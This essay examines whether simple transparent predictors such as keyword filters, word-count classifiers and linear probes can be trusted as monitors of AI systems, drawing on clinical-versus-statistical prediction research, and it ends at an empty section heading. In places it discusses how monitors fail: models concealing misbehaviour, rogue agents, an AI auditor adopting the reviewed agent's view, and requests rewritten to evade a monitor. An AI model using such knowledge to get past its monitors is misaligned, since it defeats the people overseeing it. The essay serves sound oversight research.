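# Should simple transparent predictors be trusted as monitors of complex AI systems?

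## The question and its terms

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that scores another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags those that may be harmful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a monitor's purpose is to prevent harm by detecting concerning behaviour and triggering an automated safeguard or a human review. Some monitors are very simple, such as a list of forbidden words or a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers. Others are themselves large language models. Part of the support for the simple ones comes from outside computing. Since the 1950s, researchers have found that simple statistical rules predict as well as expert judges or better. It is unsettled how far that finding applies to overseeing capable AI models.

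Developers need monitors because AI systems handle more text than people can read. Google's API, through which other companies' software uses Google's models, carried nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Keeping up would take roughly a hundred million people, each reading 250 words a minute without a break.

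Agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, leave records that are hard to read even after the fact. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the swarm left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. METR warned that these models were often unreliable, that one of them tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review, and that the investigation had no robust protection against deceptive analysis.

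Using one model to monitor another is normal practice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as common monitors of agents, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. A simpler monitor is attractive because it costs little to run, and a word list has no aims of its own that could lead it to hide the misbehavior of the model it monitors.

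Developers use monitors to detect misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that a person asks a model for help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. Misalignment means that the model itself acts against its developer's or user's intentions, for example by cheating on a task or working around a restriction.

### Kinds of monitor

A written rule is a monitor stated explicitly in words or code. The simplest example is a keyword filter that flags every message containing the word "ransomware". Another is a check that the amount in an agent's payment order is a positive number below 500. Anyone can work out beforehand what such a rule will do. For example, the keyword filter will flag a hospital administrator's question about how to recover from a ransomware attack, but it will pass a request for a program that locks people's files until they pay.

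A small classifier is a separately trained model far smaller than the model it monitors. A familiar example is a spam filter based on word counts. Its makers collect messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam and use them to fit a weight for each word. The filter then adds up the weights of the words in each new message. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested classifiers of this type as monitors. They used TF-IDF, a refined word count that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others, so "the" counts for almost nothing.

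Small classifiers can also be neural networks. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the earliest guards companies deployed were classifiers that sorted single texts into a fixed list of harm categories. "Small" here is relative to the watched model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a classifier 2% of that model's size as one yardstick in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. If the watched model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this classifier has two billion.

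A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. The network produces a long list of these numbers for every token at each layer. The probe's weights are trained to tell two classes of text or behaviour apart. For instance, a probe for cyberattacks should give a high score when the activations resemble those that requests for malware produced during the probe's training.

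Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula. Take a text S of *n* tokens, and let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the lists of activations for each token at one chosen layer. The probe has a single list of weights, *w*, as long as each list of activations. Its score is the average

f(S) = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

where *w*·*x* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. A fitted constant *b* shifts the score, and the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor flags the text if

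σ(f(S) + *b*) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer picks. Suppose a text has one token with three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and −2. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. With *b* at zero, the logistic function turns this into about 0.62, so the probe flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 and passes it at 0.9.

Real probes differ from this example mainly in length. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) includes one with 5,377 parameters, a weight for each of a layer's 5,376 activations plus *b*. To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the watched model and record the activations. They then adjust *w* and *b*, but not the model itself, until the probe's outputs are as close as possible to 1 for the harmful texts and 0 for the harmless ones.

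The word "probe" also covers more elaborate designs. Kramár and colleagues test some that first pass the activations through a small neural network, and others that use the activations to set how much each token counts. These also take little compute to run, but they are not plain weighted sums, so a good result for "probes" was not always obtained with linear ones.

The language-model monitor, at the other end of the range, is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to judge whether a text or action is harmful. In one common test, researchers give it the whole transcript of an agent's work and ask for a suspicion score. Kramár and colleagues note that a language-model monitor as capable as the watched model can double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe adds little because it reuses activations that the watched model has already computed. Developers can use both. OpenAI's *How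 we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system with activation probes at the bottom, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and finally a human response.

### Measuring errors

A monitor can miss a harmful case or flag a harmless one. Suppose that it scores 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
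|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Machine-learning papers usually call the false alarm rate the false positive rate and the miss rate the false negative rate. These rates all differ from the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 of 125 in this table and would be far lower if harmful requests were rarer.

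Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also sets off more false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Hall and Thompson report their catch rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how many runs are monitored. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs in five months. At a 5% rate, ten million harmless runs would set off half a million false alarms.

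Someone therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted combination of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over benign requests. They study cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble the ordinary work of people who defend networks. A developer who considered one missed attack worse than a thousand false alarms would choose different weights and so set a different threshold for the same probe.

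AUROC, which requires no threshold, is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table's 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests form 90,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the harmful request scores higher. Ivanova and colleagues report it, under the shorter name AUC, because their main score depends on how one tunes the threshold.

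Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, a developer might test two monitors on 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. The first scores 90 of the harmful requests above every harmless one and the other ten below every harmless one. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch 90% of the harmful requests with no false alarms. The second scores every harmful request above 810 of the harmless ones but below the other 90. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches nothing until the developer accepts a false alarm rate of 10%.

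### What "simple and transparent" can mean

People call a monitor simple and transparent for at least three reasons: it has few fitted weights, it follows a rule that a person can read, or it takes inputs that a person can understand. A monitor often has some of these properties but not others.

A keyword filter has no fitted weights, its whole rule fits in a sentence, and its inputs are words. A classifier based on word counts may have tens of thousands of weights, but each one belongs to a word, so a reviewer can look up how much "exploit" adds to the score. A neural classifier with two billion parameters takes the same understandable text as input, but nobody can follow how it combines the words.

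A linear probe is simple, but its weights are hard to interpret. Its formula takes one line, and it has very few weights compared with a large model. *Beyond Linear Probes* compares a probe with 5,377 parameters to language-model monitors that it estimates have around 8 billion. But the probe's inputs are activations, which have no names, so knowing that activation number 3,012 has a weight of 0.4 reveals nothing about what the probe responds to. Suppose the harmful texts in the training data happened to contain more swearing than the harmless ones. A word-count classifier that learned to rely on swearing would have visibly large weights on swear words. If the probe made the same mistake, its list of weights would look like any other, and its makers would have to find the fault by testing it on polite requests for harmful things.

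The rules in the expert studies typically combined a small number of named facts about a person, such as test scores. A linear probe does the same arithmetic on quantities that no one chose or can name. This difference matters for any argument that relies on those studies.

### The argument and its conclusion

The case for simple monitors that starts from the expert studies is best read as a reconstruction, since its parts come from separate fields. It has four steps:

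1. Simple fixed rules predict as well as expert judges, or better, across many subjects.
2. The reasons for this are general. They concern how rules and people combine information, and do not depend on the subject.
3. Monitoring an AI system is a prediction task of the same sort: from the signs available, estimate whether a case is harmful.
4. Therefore simple monitors deserve trust in the oversight of AI systems.

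The expert studies compare simple rules with expert judgment, and a rule can beat an expert even when both predict badly. A hospital that must use one or the other still has reason to prefer the rule. But a developer who wants to know whether a monitor will catch a dangerous agent needs the monitor's error rate.

The claim that monitoring is the same sort of task also needs defence. The expert studies compare expert judgment, in which a person combines the data in their head, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same data. A language-model monitor fits neither description well. It is a trained statistical model, but nobody wrote down the procedure it uses to assess a transcript, and depending on its settings it may give different answers when asked twice. Rules might therefore not have the same advantage over it that they have over tired or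 inconsistent people.

A prediction of relapse can be checked against what later happens to the patient, but often no later event shows whether an agent's transcript contained misbehaviour. METR had human reviewers label the transcripts that Hall and Thompson used, so the catch rates measure agreement with the reviewers' judgment. A person trying to misuse a model, or a model that is concealing misbehaviour, may also act differently to evade the monitor, whereas an illness does not change to avoid being predicted.

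In the conclusion of the argument, trusting a monitor means relying on it for a stated task, at a stated error rate, under stated conditions. For example, "This probe catches 80% of requests for help with malware, at a false alarm rate of 5%, in single English prompts of under a thousand words" is testable, while "Linear probes are trustworthy" is too vague to test. The first claim does not cover long conversations or other languages. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure misses separately for short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, attacks inside long documents, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and automated red-teaming (organised attempts to defeat a safeguard to measure its strength).

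For agents inside a company, monika_j and Hobbhahn likewise split reliance on monitors into separate claims: that the monitors cover every setting where the agents work, and that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue. Even a probe with an excellent catch rate can't detect a rogue agent if nobody records that agent's activations.

Whether a monitor can be trusted depends on the task as much as on the conditions. Hall and Thompson judge that the AI auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but are not a feasible approach when the overseer has to catch nearly every instance.

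## Studies of simple rules against expert judges

Psychologists did most of the research behind the argument's first step, the claim that simple fixed rules predict at least as well as expert judges. In a typical study, a rule and one or more experts predict an outcome for each person in a group, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. The researcher then compares both sets of predictions with what happened.

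### The first comparisons

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the earliest such study to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts, such as type of crime, sentence length and age, from the records of men on parole from Illinois prisons. He counted each fact as either for or against the man and, without fitting any weights, scored him by the number in his favour.

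Men with higher scores violated parole much less often. In a table of 1,000 cases that the sociologist Schuessler reprints, the violation rate was 1.5% for men with 16 or more points, 44% for those with seven to nine, and 76% for those with two to four.

Prison psychiatrists had also predicted how the men would do. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two methods in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the work that started the long debate on the subject. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's figures:

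| | Checklist | One psychiatrist | Another psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of success that were right | 76% | 85% | 80% |
| Predictions of failure that were right | 69% | 30% | 51% |

The psychiatrists were somewhat better when they predicted success and much worse when they predicted failure. They had also set some men aside as doubtful, whereas the checklist gave a prediction for everyone, so their percentages leave out an unknown number of hard cases. For that reason Meehl thought it safe to favour the checklist. The base rate helps to put the numbers in proportion. About 28% of the men in Burgess's table violated parole, so a blanket prediction of success would have been right about 72% of the time, not far short of the checklist's 76%. The checklist was useful mainly for picking out the men who would fail. (Meehl gave the size of the study as 1,000 cases. Grove and Meehl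 correct this to 3,000, from three prisons, and mention three psychiatrists.)

Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study compared college counsellors with an equation. For each of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota, a clerk entered the student's high school rank and aptitude test score into a formula fitted to earlier students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, saw both numbers and much more, including personality test scores and an eight-page form about the student's life. Each counsellor also interviewed the students they made predictions for.

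Sarbin measured success by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means predictions and outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. For women, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with first-term grades, and the counsellors' had 0.69. For men, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35. Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant, but Meehl's book, in the passage Pollock quotes, reports no significant difference between the methods. With only 73 men in the sample, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so the book's conclusion is safer. The counsellors' extra information and the interview did not make their predictions more accurate than the formula's.

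Wittman found a much larger gap in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman drew up a scale of 30 items and weighted each by judging its importance in earlier research. Psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began. Going by Grove and Meehl's breakdown for 343 patients, the scale predicted the right one of five outcome categories for about 81% of them, and the staff did so for about 45%. The staff also judged how each treatment had turned out, which if anything should have favoured their own predictions. Many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. A rule can therefore combine its inputs mechanically even when those inputs are human judgments.

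Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated. Some of the ties leaned toward the experts. In a 1936 comparison at Harvard, three members of the dean's office and a formula predicted the grades of 100 freshmen, and the formula came second of the four.

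Meehl did not think the evidence yet justified a sweeping generalisation. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. He also complained that researchers had reported too little about the clinicians' skill. For example, one clinician was known only to be a Bavarian physician.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) singles out two of Meehl's ground rules for such studies as the most important. First, the expert and the statistical rule should have exactly the same data. Second, the statistical rule's accuracy must not depend on chance patterns in the cases used to derive it. A formula with many weights can fit quirks of one group of patients that the next group will not share. Researchers can guard against this by testing the formula on new cases, setting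 equal weights in advance, or using a sample so large that chance patterns hardly matter.

Many studies break the first condition, nearly always by giving the expert more data than the rule. If the rule still predicts better, as in Sarbin's figures for men, that is even stronger evidence for the rule. But if the expert predicts better, nobody can tell whether the expert combined the data more skilfully or just had more of it.

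Dawes and colleagues attribute some of the medical exceptions to the expert having more information than the rule. In a 1989 study, an intensive care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score computed from signs of illness and health history. But the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, and may have noticed things the score did not include. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than such judgments did. A win for the expert would be especially convincing if the expert had less information than the rule, but Dawes and colleagues found no study with that design.

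### Observations that experts could not combine

Some studies separate what an expert notices from what the expert concludes. The best known is Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of patients who had died of Hodgkin's disease. Pathologists rated biopsy slides from 193 patients on nine features they considered relevant, then gave each slide an overall severity rating. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the correlations between the overall ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, and some ran in the wrong direction. A weighted sum of the nine feature ratings did predict survival, though only modestly.

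Meehl had reported a similar result for experts who read records of first interviews and predicted how clients would progress. A crude index built from these readers' ratings correlated 0.52 with progress in 47 new cases. The readers' overall predictions had no validity, and they did not agree with one another.

Dawes also studied 111 graduate students who had entered the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where he taught, between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them on a five-point scale from dropping out in academic difficulty to outstanding. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three facts in the students' applications: score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admissions test), undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of their undergraduate college.

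With weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half, the three facts correlated at 0.38 with the faculty ratings. Dawes also tried unit weighting, standardising the three facts and adding them up equally, and the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings of the applicants correlated at 0.19 with the faculty ratings.

That last figure is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could calculate the correlation for only 23 of the 111 students. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.56, a range that includes the 0.48 for equal weights. The committee had also admitted every student in the sample, so most presumably had good ratings, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower the correlation. The study is better evidence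 that equal weights can match fitted ones than that the committee predicted poorly.

In a larger study of parole in Pennsylvania, both the interviewers and a simple formula predicted poorly. John Carroll and colleagues followed parolees for a year after interviewers had rated each one's prospects and risk of future crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's final recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the parolees failed in some way, and Dawes and colleagues report that none of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the outcomes. A formula based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

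### Goldberg's rule and models of the judges

In the 1950s Meehl collected the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. The MMPI is a long questionnaire that yields scores on 11 scales. Clinicians had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and 29 clinical psychologists tried to infer the diagnosis from the profile alone. Meehl chose this task because psychologists believed that the two groups differed in complicated patterns across the scales, which a simple sum of the scores should miss.

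Lewis Goldberg found a plain sum that did well. In his 1965 monograph *Diagnosticians vs. Diagnostic Signs* he proposed adding three scales and subtracting two:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The letters stand for lie, paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia, an old term for obsessive anxiety. The rule classifies a patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more and as neurotic if it is lower. A patient who scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 65 and 80 on the other two has a total of 50 + 70 + 75 − 65 − 80 = 50, so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic.

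The rule was right for 70% of the 861 patients, the average psychologist for 62%, and the best psychologist for 67%. Since 47% of the patients were psychotic, calling all of them neurotic would have been right for 53%.

Results varied somewhat between hospitals, which the overall figures don't show. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports correlations for the seven sites. The average psychologist (0.43) did slightly better than the rule (0.39) at one site. The best psychologist at each site did better than the rule at three, but this was not always the same person, and a hospital could have identified its best judge only after the diagnoses were known.

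Goldberg then asked whether a formula could improve on a judge without any information about who was really psychotic. For each of the 29 psychologists he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scales to that psychologist's own ratings, and used the sum to predict the diagnoses. Researchers call this bootstrapping, though it has nothing to do with the statistical method of the same name. The main correlations with the actual diagnoses, over all 861 patients, were:

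| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scales | 0.46 |
| Goldberg's five-scale rule | 0.44 |
| Best model of a judge | 0.43 |
| Best judge | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 judges' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a judge | 0.31 |
| Typical judge | 0.28 |

The models were more accurate than the judges they imitated in 25 of the 29 cases (86%), though Dawes gives 26. The improvement was small, about 0.03 on average. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and compared them with the judges on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate.

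Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one, and slightly better than modelling the average. Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may be the more powerful method, although it takes more work because every judge must look at every case.

Dawes knew of only one published failure of bootstrapping, a study by Robert Libby. Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the models of the officers about 72%. When Goldberg corrected the lopsided distributions of the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models did better than their officers, so the result depended on how the inputs were prepared. A formula fitted to actual bankruptcies was right about 82% of the firms, better than both the officers and their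 models.

### The meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies on a common scale. The largest one on this question, by William Grove and four colleagues, covers 136 studies and 617 comparisons. They included English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health, as long as the rule had only information that the human judge also had. They excluded comparisons in which the rule and the judge made predictions about different people, because one might have had easier cases.

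In their summary of the results, Grove and Meehl counted a study in favour of either method only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%. By that standard, mechanical prediction was better in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were better in eight. In the full report, published in 2000, Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction had an average advantage of about 10%. Depending on the method of analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

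Grove and Meehl looked for a subject in which experts had the advantage and were disappointed not to find one. The eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious feature in common. Experience and training made little difference to how the clinicians compared with the rules, even though the "clinicians" in the 136 studies ranged from medical specialists to people with no experience of the task.

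Almost half the studies are ties. Grove and Meehl note that a rule is usually cheaper than an expert, so a tie is a reason to prefer the rule. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. The same reasoning would favour a cheap monitor that did no worse than an expensive one, but a tie is not evidence that the cheap one is more accurate.

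The meta-analysis compares mechanical prediction with human judgment, and "mechanical" covers much more than simple rules. Any program with repeatable answers counts, including a language-model monitor whose settings make it repeat its answers exactly. Some of the 136 studies used pattern recognition or early artificial intelligence. Weighted sums did best on average. Unweighted sums of raw scores did less well, which qualifies Dawes's admissions result, since he had standardised his scores first. These results do not show that simple programs predict better than complicated ones.

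In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, which concentrated on mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies over 56 years, in which statistical methods had "somewhat greater accuracy" overall. In 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The size of the advantage varied with what was being predicted, the type of formula, and how much information the practitioners and the formula each had.

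### Later tests and the limits of the rule

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout generalize these findings. They propose a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling", the principle that for problems of social prediction, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts given the same evidence, and typically more so. One of their examples is a formula that predicted 83% of the variance in the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines, better than expert tasters could. The principle covers only comparisons with human experts who have the same evidence as the rule.

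Studies of medical diagnosis give less support to simple rules. A systematic review of clinical prediction rules, which estimate from a few recorded signs whether a patient has a particular disease, found that they were rarely superior to doctors' own judgment. Usually one method missed fewer diagnoses while the other cleared more patients as free of the disease. The reviewers thought that different thresholds probably explained the differences. A rule and a doctor may be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones and differ only in how high the risk must be before they act. Many of the older studies report a single hit rate, so readers cannot separate the ability to tell patients apart from the choice of threshold.

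Behavioural scientists have also done badly at prediction in their own field. In a 2022 paper, *Simple Models Predict Behavior at Least as Well as Behavioral Scientists*, Dillon Bowen analysed five studies in which 640 of them predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were no better, and often worse, than those of linear models and crude rules of thumb, such as assuming that an intervention to change behaviour will have no effect. The scientists tended to overestimate how well interventions work. Always predicting no effect can be hard to beat when most true effects are small, but it cannot identify the interventions with large effects. Similarly, a monitor that never flagged anything could be hard to beat on accuracy if failures were rare, but it would miss every failure.

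### When judges can overrule the rule

Grove and Meehl object to simply using both a rule and expert judgment, because the two often disagree about a particular person. A college cannot both admit and reject the same applicant, so somebody must decide which answer to follow. The same problem arises when experts see the rule's answer and may try to improve on it, and in layered monitoring such as OpenAI's, where a reviewer may dismiss what a probe has flagged.

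In an early study by Melton, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than a formula with two inputs, and three were more accurate, though not significantly. Counsellors who knew the formula's answer still tended to do slightly worse than the formula. But the formula's table did help the weakest counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones when they had it.

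Goldberg found in 1968 that experts who knew a simple rule for reading MMPI profiles made less valid judgments than the rule alone. Dana Leli and Susan Filskov got a similar result in 1984 for diagnosing progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. Their decision rule was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians working from the same data were right in 58% and inexperienced ones in 63%. Seeing the rule's results raised the experienced group's accuracy to 75% and the inexperienced group's to 68%, both still below the rule's own accuracy.

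Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen tested whether knowing more about a subject makes people more willing to depart from a rule. They asked people to pick which of several baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in a given year, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have scored higher by always following it. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested combining a rule with human judgment in only a few settings.

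People are sometimes clearly right to overrule a formula, and Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and gives a probability of 90%. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that he won't go.

It is hard to recognise a real "broken leg", an exception that justifies overruling the rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained the poor results of overruling in a 1989 article: judges who treat too many ordinary cases as exceptions will overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. Judges are in a stronger position when they have information that the rule lacks. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied business forecasts where managers had such information, and recommended giving the model and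 the manager equal weight.

Oregon's psychology department tried using a simple rule to screen applicants before its admissions committee judged the rest. Dawes calculated that a cut-off on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of applicants without losing anyone the committee accepted. Before relying on it, he tested it on his colleagues for a year. He told them they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included those below it who seemed to have some special strength. None was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. The cut-off therefore agreed with the committee about the weakest applicants, but we can't tell whether either was right about them, because nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done.

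### The rivals, the data and the outcomes

Most of these studies compared the rule with one person working without help. Pooling the judgments of 29 psychologists raised their correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, which narrowed the gap to the rule's 0.44. No study in this tradition compared a rule with a judge that could read thousands of pages without tiring, as a language-model monitor can.

The data also came in a form that a formula could use. Dawes reports that he could find no study in which clinical judgment was superior when both methods used the same codable inputs. He credits experts with knowing what to look for, which a formula cannot determine for them. A transcript of an AI agent's work has no ready list of 21 facts. Somebody has to choose what to count, and if the list omits the sign that matters, no weighting of the others can recover it. A linear probe needs no such list, but no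 expert has chosen its inputs.

The outcomes predicted in these studies were also common. About a quarter of Pennsylvania's parolees failed, nearly half of the MMPI patients were psychotic, and exactly half of Libby's firms went bankrupt. Harmful cases may be far rarer among those a monitor checks, and a hit rate that would be impressive in a hospital can then be useless. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a rule that is right about 70% of harmful cases and 70% of harmless ones would catch 70 of the 100 harmful cases in every 100,000, but it would also flag 29,970 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 430 would be correct.

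Researchers also eventually learned how the parolees and patients had fared. Grove and Meehl advise clinics that doubt whether a published rule applies to their own patients to test it on a few hundred cases and count the hits and misses. A company that monitors AI agents often has no such outcomes to count and may have to train its monitor on human reviewers' labels. The monitor would then imitate human judges, as Goldberg's models did. Those models did slightly better than their judges, but Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that if all the judges share a mistaken belief about what some piece of information means, a model of them will repeat the mistake.

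Finally, hardly anyone in these studies was trying to defeat the rule. Firms and students did not know which formula a researcher would later apply to them. Psychiatric patients can slant their answers, and the lie scale in Goldberg's rule exists partly to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Oregon eventually published its admissions formula, and fewer people applied. An applicant who learned the formula could do little about four years of grades, but someone who learns how a monitor scores requests for malware can rewrite the request in a minute and try again.

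## Why simple rules win and when they lose

The argument for simple monitors assumes that simple rules succeed for reasons that would apply to AI oversight as well as to parole and medicine. Researchers have credited the success of simple rules to their consistency, the small number of weights they have to estimate, the way studies score predictions, and the tendency of complicated rules to fail when conditions change. The mathematics behind each explanation also shows when that explanation no longer applies.

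### Consistency

A person who assesses the same case twice may give two different answers, perhaps because of tiredness or because of the case that came just before. Psychologists measure the cost of such inconsistency with the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The model starts from the cues, the facts available about each case. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the actual outcomes and another to the judge's predictions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two:

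*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

Every letter stands for a correlation:

- *r*ₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best.
- *R*ₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that fits them best.
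- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge picks up something valid that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

If predictability is 0.6, matching 0.9, consistency 0.7 and *C* zero, the judge's achievement is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. Replacing the judge with the weighted sum fitted to the judge's own predictions raises consistency to 1 and achievement to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The gain comes entirely from removing the judge's inconsistency, which is how Goldberg's models of psychologists could predict better than the psychologists.

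The advantage disappears if the judge has enough information that the sum leaves out. In the same example, the square root is about 0.57, so the judge matches the model when *C* reaches 0.28. At a *C* of 0.4, the judge's achievement is 0.61.

In practice *C* is usually small. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers (the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers). On average, predictability was 0.79, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and *C* only 0.05. The judges achieved 0.55, and models of the judges would have achieved 0.64. The models' advantage was largest when outcomes were predictable and judges inconsistent. It was smaller when the judges had more expertise or had to find the cues themselves.

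Simple models of experts may be only slightly more accurate than the experts on realistic tasks. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) analysed 52 tasks that resembled real decisions, excluding studies in which judges received feedback. Linear models of the judges outperformed the judges in 42 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). It was zero for four people, two of them experts, who forecast temperature and rainfall. The true size of the gain is uncertain, because the average rose to 0.23 when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems.

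This explanation only weakly supports choosing simple monitors over language-model monitors. A language-model monitor set to repeat its answers exactly has no random variation to remove. Its *R*ₛ could still be below 1, because it may combine the cues in a complicated but repeatable way that no weighted sum can match. Replacing it with a weighted sum would remove only these complicated patterns, which helps only if they are mostly wrong. If the monitor's answers vary, its developer can reduce the variation by asking several times and averaging the scores.

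### Few weights to estimate

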